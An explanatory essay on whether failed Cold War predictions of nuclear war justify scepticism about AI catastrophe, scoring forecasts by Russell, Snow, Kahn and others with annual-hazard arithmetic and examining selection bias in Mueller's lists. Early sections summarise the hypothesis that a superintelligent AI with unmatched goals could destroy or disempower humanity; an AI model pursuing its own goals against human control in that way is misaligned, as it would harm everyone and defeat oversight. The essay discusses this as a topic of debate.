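# Failed Cold War predictions of nuclear war and what they say about AI catastrophe

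## What is the argument from failed nuclear predictions to AI?

Some writers cite failed predictions of nuclear war as a reason to doubt today's warnings about artificial intelligence. During the Cold War, many scientists, strategists and intellectuals publicly predicted, with or without giving a date, that states would probably or certainly use nuclear weapons in war. No state has done so since 1945. Some AI researchers now say that their own technology could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Sceptics answer that eminent people once said similar things about another unprecedented technology and were wrong.

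### The standoff and the warnings

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Both then built thousands of much more powerful weapons and put many of them on long-range missiles. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the missiles' flight time at under 40 minutes and estimates that a war would have killed hundreds of millions of people. Each government relied on deterrence, preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. The two sides came close to fighting more than once, most famously over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The confrontation ended with very little violence, and the political scientist John Mueller (2026) cites this in *Artificial Intelligence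 and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* against those who had thought a war unavoidable. The weapons remain, but the world had cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent by 2018, according to an essay that year by the psychologist Steven Pinker.

AI catastrophe, informally called "AI doom", means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. It is an existential risk, a category that The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes as threats to humanity as a species rather than to individuals, with nuclear war as another example. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer on society and industry, traces the most influential campaigners on this risk to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky broadly claims that a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default destroy humanity while pursuing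 its own goals, unless its builders match those goals to human ones on the first attempt.

In September 2026 the warnings reached a much wider public. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the probability that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". By November there were higher estimates. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quoted the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the probability at perhaps 20 per cent that AI systems with unintended goals would end normal life within a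 year. He counted major wars and the release of bioweapons, as well as death and enslavement, as an end to normal life.

Other estimates are far lower. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with a better than average record of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction through AI by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who spoke to the newspaper, thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but she takes the spread of estimates as a sign that nobody knows.

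### Credence, reference class and base rate

Those percentages are credences, the probabilities that people assign to claims. People often set a credence by looking at a reference class, which is the set of past cases they consider similar enough to the new case to predict it. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set.

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave the example of someone waiting for the ten o'clock bus who knows that the operator cancels about one bus in a hundred. Past buses are the reference class and the base rate of cancellation is 1 per cent, so before ten o'clock the person should be 99 per cent confident that the bus is on its way. Suppose the bus has not arrived by ten past ten, and that one in twenty of the buses that run is at least that late. Over 10,000 mornings, the operator would cancel the bus 100 times, and a bus that was running would be this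 late 495 times. The person's credence that today's bus is cancelled should therefore rise from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent (100 out of 595).

The example also shows where such reasoning can go wrong. If it has snowed heavily overnight, the 1 per cent figure is a poor guide, and the traveller should count only snowy mornings, when the operator may cancel half the service. The timetable doesn't show which mornings to count, so the traveller has to judge which features of the day affect whether buses run. People who disagree about nuclear forecasts and AI mostly disagree over this kind of judgement.

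### The premises, and three ways to read them

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. During the Cold War, many well-informed people made nuclear forecasts.
2. The war that they forecast did not happen.
3. Today's warnings of AI catastrophe are of the same kind as those nuclear forecasts.
4. When forecasts of a certain kind have failed, a new forecast of that kind deserves less trust than it would otherwise have earned.
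5. People should therefore hold a lower credence in AI catastrophe than the warnings alone would lead them to hold.

Few people would dispute the second premise, and the fourth is ordinary learning from experience. The argument's success depends almost entirely on the third, where "of the same kind" is ambiguous. The forecasts could be alike in who makes them, what events they predict, or what reasoning they rely on. Each reading gives a different argument with its own evidence and weak points, and sceptics often switch between them within a page.

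One version of the argument, which might be called the alarm-bias version, holds that people who predict technological doom lean towards alarm and that listeners should correct for this. Pinker gives the fullest explanation of the bias. He argues that because nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the outcomes, a stated probability of a rare disaster is little more than a report of how confident its author feels. Several pressures push that feeling upwards. People judge an event likelier when they can easily picture it (the availability bias), and they give bad news more weight than good. Commentators also look serious when they sow fear and complacent when they stay calm. Lewis adds a commercial motive, since companies know that frightening stories draw larger audiences.

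If all this is true, it shows only that the warnings carry less information than they seem to. A juror who learns that a witness is unreliable should set the testimony aside, but has not learned that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, someone convinced by the alarm-bias version should return to the probability of catastrophe they would have assigned without the warnings, which could be high or low.

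The rarity version supplies the missing number with a claim about events: predicted technological catastrophes rarely happen, so this one probably will not either. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, opens this way, citing the philosopher Bertrand Russell's long odds against surviving the nuclear age and then the biologist Paul Ehrlich's expectation of mass famine. Lewis has a similar list, from a magazine's announcement in 1964 that an age of famine had begun, through claims in the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain four billion people (it now holds eight), to peak oil. Nuclear war is only one of many entries on such lists, and removing it would hardly change the result. The problem is the choice of entries. A list of famines that never came may be a poor guide to a technology that nobody has built before, and a list of alarms that its compiler remembers as false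 will show a base rate of zero however often such alarms prove right. Human extinction raises a further difficulty, because no one would be alive to record it.

The remaining version, the persuasive-argument version, applies to a reader who has gone through the case for AI catastrophe, cannot find the mistake, and concludes that the case is probably right. It does not depend on biased forecasters or a long list of failed predictions. Cold War readers were in the same position. Hans Morgenthau, a leading political scientist of his day, held in 1979 that the international system was too unstable to last and that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Mueller contrasts that passage with the stability that followed. Russell reasoned that the only possible outcomes were extinction, barbarism or a single world government, but none of them happened. If able people could find such arguments compelling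 and be wrong, then failing to find the flaw in an argument for doom is weaker evidence for its conclusion than it seems to the reader.

This version makes the most use of the nuclear case, since few other false alarms were as well reasoned. It also has the narrowest scope, because it rests on a single failed argument, and that failure counts most against people who claim to have shown that doom is nearly certain. It counts much less against somebody who puts the chance of doom at 10 per cent, because that person has already allowed a 90 per cent chance that the argument fails somewhere.

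### What the sceptics think about nuclear war

Mueller argues most directly from failed nuclear forecasts to AI. He begins with interwar predictions that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, then turns to Morgenthau and to *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 best-seller that presented abolition of the weapons or the end of everything as the only choices. He says "cosmic alarmists" have now moved on to AI after worrying about Japan, China and terrorism. He also notices a difference that weakens his comparison. Morgenthau said that nothing could be done, so events could refute him, whereas those who warn of a 10 per cent risk can say in ten years' time that they were 90 per cent right. Mueller means this as a complaint about evasiveness, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the two sets of forecasts are alike, since a forecaster who puts the risk at 10 per cent, unlike one who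 is certain of catastrophe, thinks a decade without it is the most likely outcome.

Lewis, Pinker and Landau-Taylor are all sceptical about AI catastrophe, and yet they disagree about the very case on which the argument depends.

Lewis treats fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong, and he dismisses the claim of an existential threat as nonsense. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe, and he uses this to explain the other fears. In his account, films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* taught audiences that uncontrolled science endangers humanity, and that belief outlasted the circumstances that produced it. This history of the fear may well be accurate, but people can get a belief from films and still be right, and Lewis offers little about AI systems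 themselves to show that they are wrong.

Pinker similarly separates AI from nuclear war. He puts annihilation by AI in the same class as the Y2K bug, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, but countries that had hardly prepared also came through without trouble. He places nuclear war with climate change, among the threats that are real and "nowhere near being solved", and one of his objections to AI alarm is that it uses up attention the nuclear danger deserves. He rests his case on arguments that don't depend on the record of failed nuclear predictions. He argues that people who fear a power-hungry machine confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolution combined in humans but engineers need not combine in machines. He thinks the other scenario, in which a machine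 destroys humanity as a side effect of some task, would require designers brilliant enough to build the machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

Landau-Taylor counts nuclear war among the apocalypses that failed to arrive, but he mainly faults the prediction that such a war would end civilisation. In his account, that prediction rested first on blast, then on the "cobalt bomb" that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1950 as a way of spreading long-lived fallout, and in the 1980s on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. He considers each version badly founded, and against nuclear winter he cites smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017, which cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models implied. Whether or not he is right about the science, decades of peace between nuclear powers are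 evidence about whether war would break out, but almost no evidence about whether it would end civilisation.

His more general diagnosis helps the persuasive-argument version. He argues that popular fears of this type begin with careful thinkers who describe how some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and who are usually right within their assumptions. Others then make the mistake of moving from "possible in principle" to "soon" with little support, and journalists and novelists drop the remaining caveats. Most of the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. He thinks the case for AI doom contains the same unsupported step. But he also accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and he says each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits, apart from the general pattern.

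The disagreement matters for the third premise. If Lewis and Pinker are right about the bomb, at least one alarm about a new technology was justified even though the feared event never happened. A sceptic who counts nuclear war as a false alarm needs some reason beyond the absence of a war to think that the danger was small.

### The main replies

Scott Alexander has twice criticised the general form of the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In a post about an old scare over coffee, he replied that one false alarm proves nothing unless false alarms are shown to be more common than neglected dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagined a doctor who objects to each larger dose of an untested drug, looks foolish after every safe dose, and is right about the fatal one; a warning that the next step might cross an unknown threshold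 does not become a failed prediction when that step turns out to be safe. The forum post *Memetic Judo #1*, a response to the label "doomsday prophets", accepts the argument as a legitimate but weak induction and classes nuclear war as a real danger that global cooperation averted. In response to the related charge that AI researchers have been "crying wolf", a commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked for a named person and an actual prediction of AI danger that has since proved false.

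In the same discussion, another reader asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless if no safe dose ever counts against his view. One answer was that he should say beforehand how likely he thinks harm is at each dose, so that each safe dose lowers his confidence that the drug is harmful by a definite amount.

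## What did the Cold War forecasters predict, and how wrong were they?

Few Cold War forecasters named an event, a date and a probability. Without all three, it is impossible to say exactly how much a peaceful year should lower confidence in a forecast. Later writers tend to quote only a striking phrase or two, which makes the forecasts seem more alike than they were. Some forecasters expected a single explosion and others a world war, and several attached conditions that these quotations leave out.

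### What the forecasters wrote

In "The Future of Mankind" (1950), Bertrand Russell expected extinction, barbarism or a single world government before the end of the century, unless something "unforeseeable" happened. A list in UnHerd (2021) of possible reasons for his mistake includes the question of whether it was really unforeseeable in 1950 that people would muddle through. If Russell's exception covered muddling through, almost no outcome could have proved him wrong.

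Russell ruled out a world in which rival armed states reached the year 2000 intact, and he was wrong. He did not predict nuclear war outright, since world government was one of his three outcomes. Eleven years later he was less definite. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) wrote only that the human race "may soon be dying", and he closed his first chapter with an imagined plea to the Egyptian god Osiris for a respite, which "perhaps" would be heard. Because he claimed only that extinction was possible, no amount of peace could refute him.

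In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 address, the British novelist C. P. Snow said that accepting limits on nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop testing, carried what he called a finite risk. Without a test agreement, he predicted, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would accelerate and other countries would join in. China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

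Snow's reason was statistical. He said scientists knew from experience that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with nuclear weapons in perhaps six years. If enough states made enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. The cause didn't matter to his prediction, so it required much less than a world war, and an accidental explosion at an airbase would have proved him right.

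In *Atomic Obsession*, a book attacking the fear of nuclear weapons, Mueller (2010) cites Snow's forecast several times. In the preface, he presents it as an unconditional certainty that several weapons would go off within ten years. In a later chapter, he restores part of the condition, that the arms race continues and accelerates, but still omits the lack of a test agreement and the spread of bombs to other countries.

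The same chapter quotes another 1960 prediction, by the American strategist Herman Kahn. Kahn firmly believed that "unless we have more serious and sober thought" about strategy, the world would not reach 2000, and perhaps not even 1965, without a cataclysm. He also thought it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades.

The forecasters with the strongest credentials were five arms-control experts at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War*, Monique Burns reported for Harvard's student newspaper on a public forum in December 1974, where five members of a joint Harvard-MIT seminar predicted that nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the two superpowers abandoned the arms race and advocated stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Time reported a similar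 judgement from a Harvard Magazine symposium, in which five experts thought that "some nuclear wars" were likely before the end of the century. They were the economist Thomas Schelling, the biochemist Paul Doty, the physicist Richard Garwin, the political scientist George Rathjens and the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who had helped to run the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs.

The plural "wars" suggests that these experts had in mind more than one great exchange between the superpowers. Schelling expected governments in 1999 to regulate nuclear weapons no better than Americans then controlled cheap handguns, heroin or pornography. In such a world, a war between two minor powers with a few bombs each could fulfil the forecast.

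Another forecast from 1974 appeared at the start of a best-selling book by John McPhee, which opened with the fears of people who had worked on nuclear technology. One of them, whom Mueller quotes, thought the world must expect a nuclear explosion to "kill a lot of people" once every four or five years. This forecast also included explosions outside war.

The bleakest forecast came from Hans Morgenthau, who was best known for *Politics Among Nations* (1948) and his "realist" philosophy of international relations (Arms Control Wonk, *From Here to Eternity*, 2018). According to Mueller, quoting a 1985 work by Boyle, Morgenthau believed in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a third world war fought with strategic nuclear weapons and that nothing could prevent it, though he gave no date.

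Mueller also cites a CIA director who predicted that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China got the bomb. That forecast is useful because its condition was simple.

| Forecaster | Event predicted | Deadline | Stated confidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | End of the century | Near-certain that one of the three would happen | Nothing "unforeseeable" happens |
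| Snow, 1960 | Some bombs explode, by accident or design | Ten years at most | "Certainty" | No test agreement, a faster arms race, more nuclear states |
| Kahn, 1960 | A cataclysm | 2000, perhaps 1965 | "Firm belief" | Strategic thought does not become more serious |
| CIA director, before 1964 | Nuclear war | None | "Almost inevitable" | China obtains the bomb |
| McPhee's informant, 1974 | An explosion that kills many people | One every four or five years | An expectation | None |
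| Harvard and MIT experts, 1974–75 | One or more nuclear wars | About 1999 | "Likely" | The superpowers do not abandon the arms race and back non-proliferation |
| Morgenthau, 1979 | A strategic nuclear world war | None | "Ineluctably" | None; he thought prevention impossible |

Some of the other statements Mueller quotes are forecasts of war in general more than of nuclear war. Albert Einstein said war was inevitable as long as there were sovereign nations with great power, a claim that covers any kind of war and sets no date. The American diplomat Joseph Grew concluded in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, that a future war with the Soviets was as certain as anything in the world. In 1950 the historian Arnold Toynbee thought it apparent that the war of 1939–45 was not the climax of a series of ever more intense wars. The peace between the superpowers is evidence against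 all three men's views of great-power rivalry, but nuclear weapons play little part in those views.

### Whether the conditions held

A forecaster who predicted nuclear war unless governments changed course was wrong only if governments didn't change course and war still didn't happen. That is harder to check than whether there was a war.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they went on testing underground. Snow had called a test agreement a "token" with which the restriction of nuclear arms would begin. A strict defender of Snow could say that governments had started on the safer course, so his certainty no longer applied after 1963. But Mueller finds that the arms agreements after the Cuban crisis did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity at all, which weakens this defence. The arsenals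 went on growing, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years.

Snow's "several other states" did not appear. By 1970 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested a nuclear weapon, although Israel had probably built a few without testing one. Mueller quotes a 1960 presidential candidate who made a similar prediction, that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964. Snow knew how quickly a dozen states could build a bomb, and he seems to have assumed that many of them would want to.

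His fellow scientists had predicted better when both the ability and the wish were clear. In June 1945 seven of them sent the American government the Franck Report, which Russell later praised as far-seeing. They wrote that, without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. They thought other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost exactly four years after Hiroshima.

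On a fair reading, the world of the 1960s met about half of Snow's condition. Arsenals grew, but few new states acquired nuclear weapons, and an agreement stopped some tests. His forecast was therefore not strictly wrong, but the outcome still counts against it. If the full set of conditions made explosions certain within ten years, half of them should still have made explosions quite likely, yet no bomb exploded in war or by accident.

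Kahn's condition can't be checked, because nobody can say how much serious thought would have been enough. He wrote at length about nuclear strategy, so after 1965 he could have claimed that his readers had done enough of that thinking.

The condition in the Harvard and MIT forecast is easier to judge. The superpowers had already backed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which came into force in 1970, but they did not abandon the arms race until the Cold War was ending. Schelling told the Cambridge audience that it might take 25 years for the "appetite or addiction" to nuclear weapons to disappear. He evidently did not expect the superpowers to change course in time, so his "unless" barely weakened the prediction. About fifteen of the forecast's 25 years passed under the conditions the experts feared, and the remaining ten under much safer ones.

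The CIA director has no such shelter. China got its bomb, the condition was met in full, and no nuclear war followed.

### Annual hazard and the chance of surviving it

Comparing a ten-year forecast with a 25-year one requires a common unit. The annual hazard, written *h*, is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year without the event is then 1 − *h*. To get through two years, the world has to get through one and then the next, so the chance is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*). For *n* years it is

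(1 − *h*)^*n*

If the hazard is 2 per cent a year, for example, the chance of two peaceful years is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent. Each further year multiplies the result by 0.98.

The formula also works backwards. If a forecaster gives a probability *P* that the event will happen within *n* years, the annual hazard that the forecast implies is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

Taken literally, Snow's "certainty" means a probability of 100 per cent, which a single peaceful decade would disprove. A more generous reading is 99 per cent in ten years, which implies a hazard of about 37 per cent a year. If the Harvard and MIT experts meant 50 per cent by "likely", their forecast implies about 2.7 per cent a year. Snow's hazard is nearly fourteen times as high, although the two forecasts sound similar in a list of failed predictions.

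The next table gives the probability of peace over several periods if the hazard stays constant. The forty-year column roughly matches the Cold War from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the opening of the Berlin Wall in 1989, and the eighty-year column roughly matches the time since Nagasaki.

| Annual hazard | 10 years without war | 25 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
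| 1% | 90% | 78% | 67% | 45% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| 2.7% (the experts' "likely") | 76% | 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 37% (Snow's "certainty") | 1% | 0.001% | one in 100 million | practically zero |

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of going forty years without one is about 67 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is about 45 per cent. Someone who held either estimate in 1949 had no reason to be astonished that there had been no nuclear war by 1989. At 10 per cent a year, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent, so someone who believed that figure should have concluded well before 1989 that it was too high.

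Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification, since 1962, the year of the Cuban crisis, was surely more dangerous than 1972. When the hazard varies, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the chances for each year. If one year had a hazard of 30 per cent and the other 39 had 0.5 per cent each, the chance of getting through all forty would be about 58 per cent, the same as with a steady hazard of roughly 1.4 per cent. So the long peace limits how dangerous the whole period could plausibly have been, but it is compatible with a few weeks of extreme danger.

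The same formula supports a gloomier argument. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall (2022) points out that any hazard above zero makes an event all but inevitable if the hazard lasts long enough. He compares nuclear deterrence to a city with ten murders a year, where nobody can name the next victim but everyone can be confident that there will be one within a decade. He thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million.

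Snow's "statistical truth" was the same idea, and it is correct, but it did not justify his ten-year time limit. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of war takes 69 years to reach 50 per cent and about 458 years to reach 99 per cent, the figure used here for Snow's certainty. The annual risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long. Rendall accepts that people might solve the problem first, or that something else might destroy them, but given the Cold War record he doubts that they have anything like that much time. His claim that war is inevitable in the long run is therefore compatible with the sceptics' observation that it hasn't happened in eighty years.

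### The scores

One convenient way to score a forecast is to calculate how probable the actual outcome would have been if the forecast had been right. If Snow's "certainty" meant 99 per cent, his forecast gave the peaceful 1960s a probability of 1 per cent. Reading it as 95 per cent helps him only a little, because the hazard falls to 26 per cent a year and the probability of what happened rises to 5 per cent. Anyone who thinks his conditions were close enough to being met should regard the forecast as refuted.

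McPhee's informant made a worse forecast, of one deadly explosion every four or five years. That means a hazard of at least 20 per cent a year, and at that rate the chance of no such explosion in the 25 years after 1974 was below 1 per cent.

Russell's forecast is harder to assess because he gave no separate probability for war. If a world that failed to unite was 99 per cent certain to end in extinction or barbarism by 2000, the implied hazard was about 9 per cent a year for fifty years. The world did not unite and neither disaster happened, which refutes his claim that there were only three possible outcomes. But we still can't tell how likely he thought war was, since someone could accept his list and still expect world government to arrive in time.

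Kahn's "firm belief" might mean a 90 per cent chance of war over the forty years to 2000. That implies an annual risk of 5.6 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of peace throughout. The peaceful outcome is embarrassing for a forecaster but doesn't prove him wrong. It is even weaker evidence against Kahn because his forecast depended on a condition we can't check.

If "likely" meant 50 per cent, the Harvard and MIT experts considered peace until 1999 as probable as war, so the outcome is no evidence that they were mistaken. If it meant 70 per cent, the implied risk of war rises to 4.7 per cent a year and the probability of peace until 1999 falls to 30 per cent. Even then, peace doesn't show that they forecast badly, because accurate weather forecasters who give a 70 per cent chance of rain see a dry day three times in ten.

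Ordinary members of the public made similar forecasts. Rendall cites a 1980s study in which 44 per cent of students at one American university put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50 per cent or more. Over the roughly fifteen years remaining, a 50 per cent chance is equivalent to a risk of about 4.5 per cent a year. That estimate now looks high, but fifteen years without nuclear war do not show that it was wrong.

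Scientists often reject a hypothesis if what they observed would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening under it. By that standard, forty years without nuclear war rule out a constant risk above about 7 per cent a year. The forecasts of Snow and of McPhee's informant implied a risk far above 7 per cent, and Russell's forecast for a world without a world government was also above it. Kahn's estimate was a little below 7 per cent, and the Harvard and MIT experts' estimate was well below it.

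The predictions by Morgenthau and the CIA director are harder to judge because they gave no deadline. Morgenthau described a movement towards war that nothing could stop, but within about a decade the two most likely opponents had ended their confrontation, which is stronger evidence against him than the number of peaceful years. His word "ineluctably" could still prove literally correct, since a constant risk of 1 per cent a year makes war inevitable eventually, but he can hardly have meant a war that might come centuries later.

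In the late 1950s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that deterring general war over the next decade would be "hard at best", but he gave no probability. According to Mueller, Wohlstetter said after the Cold War that he had never called war imminent and that its likelihood was "never very large". Mueller notes that he didn't say this at the time. Readers in 1959 could have taken "hard at best" to mean a 10 per cent chance of war in ten years or a 60 per cent chance. The first is about 1 per cent a year, which fits the record comfortably, while the second is nearly 9 per cent a year, which doesn't.

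All seven forecasts in the table cover the same few decades and failed because the same event didn't happen, so their scores shouldn't be added up as if each were a separate experiment. A hundred more failed forecasts of a superpower war in the 1970s would show that the belief was common, but they would add no evidence that the war was unlikely beyond what the peaceful decade already provides.

The record is more informative than it might have been because nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, not even a small one or one aimed at an army in a desert. A strategic nuclear war has to include at least one such explosion, so it can't be more likely than nuclear use of any kind. Any upper limit we can infer from these years on the probability of a single use therefore also applies to Morgenthau's world war and to the extinction on Russell's list.

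The record does little to distinguish between moderate estimates of the hazard. Forty years of peace are about 45 times as probable at an annual hazard of 1 per cent as at 10 per cent, but the likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 per cent is only 1.5. An observer in 1989 who had thought 1 and 2 per cent equally plausible should have moved only to 60–40 in favour of the lower figure.

The same weakness affects the other side. Mueller considers the likelihood that the Soviet Union would have started a major war "vanishingly small". If that means 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of forty peaceful years was 96 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 67 per cent. The first probability is only 1.4 times the second, so the peace only slightly favours Mueller's view over an estimate of the danger ten times higher. His case rests instead on other grounds, chiefly that Soviet leaders had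 no interest in a major war.

### What a nuclear war would have done

Several of the most frightening statements from the period are more about what a war would do than how likely it was. Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, called the alternative to abolishing the weapons "the final coma" and found it hard to believe that the choice would not come soon. Around the same time, the historian William McNeill wrote that the "sudden and total annihilation of the human species" was likely without global control of atomic weapons.

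Each of these statements claims both that a war will probably happen and that it would destroy humanity. The probability of destruction is the probability of war multiplied by the probability that such a war would be fatal to the species. Someone who believed in 1949 that the hazard of war was 2 per cent a year, and that half of all such wars would end in extinction, would have put the hazard of extinction at 1 per cent a year. Forty years of peace are a mild reason to lower the 2 per cent, but they don't change the estimate of one half, because there was no war in which to test it.

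Schell had to look elsewhere for evidence on that question. He drew on a Japanese study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report on the worldwide effects of many nuclear detonations, research on atmospheric disturbances, and the proceedings of a 1970 symposium on the survival of crops and livestock. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were the only inhabited cities that had been attacked with nuclear weapons. Each was hit by a single bomb that was small by later standards, so all estimates of what thousands of large bombs would do were extrapolations.

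Extrapolation can err in either direction. Mueller thinks alarmed writers have consistently exaggerated, and he points out that a one-megaton bomb releases a hundred times the energy of a ten-kiloton bomb but has a radius of destruction only about six times as large. That is still some 36 times the area, and his complaint is mostly about people who think one bomb would destroy a whole country. It applies much less to an exchange of thousands.

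Mueller's notes also record a large error on the reassuring side. Alexander de Seversky, an American major, inspected Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 for the Secretary of War. In an article the following year, he claimed that an atomic bomb would do no more damage to New York or Chicago than a ten-ton conventional bomb. No war has tested his forecast or Schell's, so events have not proved either man right or wrong about the effects of nuclear weapons.

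Many ordinary people believed both that war was fairly likely and that few would survive it. Rendall reports a 1984 American survey in which 86 per cent of respondents were unsure whether life on earth would survive a nuclear war. He also quotes the psychologist Susan Fiske, who multiplied Americans' estimates of the chance of war by their estimates of the chance of dying in one, and got about a one in three chance of being killed by a nuclear attack. For example, a 45 per cent chance of war and a 75 per cent chance of dying in it would give roughly that figure. By 2000, the peace had given a person with those beliefs good reason to lower their estimate of the chance of war, but no reason to change their estimate of the chance of dying in one.

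## Is the list of failed forecasts a fair sample?

Most readers know the forecasts in the last section only because later critics quoted them. Mueller wrote *Atomic Obsession* to relieve what he considers excessive anxiety about nuclear weapons, and an author with that aim will tend to pick predictions that look foolish in hindsight. The record could also mislead because, if a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to read the record.

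### How Mueller made his collection

In *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) accepts that nobody can refute a probabilistic forecast just by pointing out that the event didn't happen. But he thinks "the sheer number of false predictions" suggests that forecasters are "biased toward scaring people". His evidence is Mueller's collection of more than seventy such predictions, with deadlines spread over several decades.

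Those predictions are about terrorism, not war between states. *Terror predictions* (Mueller 2012), almost certainly an edition of the collection Pinker means, lists 69 dated entries from 1974 to 2011, all on terrorism. About ten mention nuclear weapons. Only one dates from the Cold War, a 1974 warning by the physicist Theodore Taylor that a crude atomic bomb was easy to make from stolen material. Pinker also seems to read the collection as being about terrorism, since he writes elsewhere in the book that nuclear terrorism has never happened, "in defiance of forty years of expert predictions". The collection may be useful evidence about people who warn of disasters, but it adds almost nothing to the record of Cold War nuclear forecasts.

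In The National Interest's *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism*, Mueller said he wanted experts to answer for predictions that were "so often flawed, flip, foolish or fatuous", and a note with the article invited readers to send him more. Reason's *Remember When 2,000 to 5,000 Al Qaeda Operatives Had Supposedly Infiltrated America?* recommended the result as "a litany of failed forecasts". This is a reasonable way to hold named people to their words but a poor way to measure how often warnings fail, because hardly anyone will answer such an invitation with a warning that came true.

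The entries are also more mixed than Pinker's phrase "false predictions" implies. Six are threats by al-Qaeda leaders and spokesmen, who had reasons besides forecasting to sound frightening. One official said only that any kind of attack could occur at any time, which a year without attacks cannot disprove. Two senators told a television interviewer in October 2001 that Osama bin Laden would be dead by Halloween. That was too optimistic, since he lived until 2011. Russell Seitz suggested in 2004 that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been too surprising to repeat, a reassurance that has held up well.

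Some of the alarms were at least partly right. In January 2007 the British government's official threat level meant that an attack was "highly likely". That June, attackers left two car bombs in London, which failed to explode, and drove a burning vehicle into Glasgow airport. Other forecasts had not yet expired in May 2012, the date on Mueller's document. The political scientist Graham Allison had written in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not "in the decade ahead", so his forecast, which turned out to be wrong, still had two years to run.

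### What a list of failures leaves out

Pinker's inference would be powerful if the collection were complete. Suppose seventy forecasters had each given an independent event a 50 per cent chance, and none of the seventy events had happened. If their estimates had been sound, the probability of that result would be about one in a billion trillion. (Whether seventy warnings about one terrorist movement count as seventy separate tests is another matter.)

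The calculation fails if someone chose the seventy because they were wrong. Forecasters whose warnings come true nine times out of ten will produce about seventy failures in 700 warnings, while forecasters whose warnings come true one time in ten will produce seventy in about 78. A collector who keeps only the failures will have seventy in both cases. To tell the good forecasters from the bad, we need to know how many warnings they gave in total.

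A sceptic can fairly reply that no terrorist has ever exploded a nuclear bomb and no state has used one in war since 1945, so the list can't have left out any correct forecasts of either event. Every such forecast whose deadline has passed and whose conditions were met has failed.

All the Cold War predictions of nuclear war failed because no nuclear war happened. The failure rate would therefore be 100 per cent however many forecasts there were and however careful the forecasters had been. To learn anything about AI from these failures, a sceptic has to widen the sample to include warnings about other dangers, including those that proved right.

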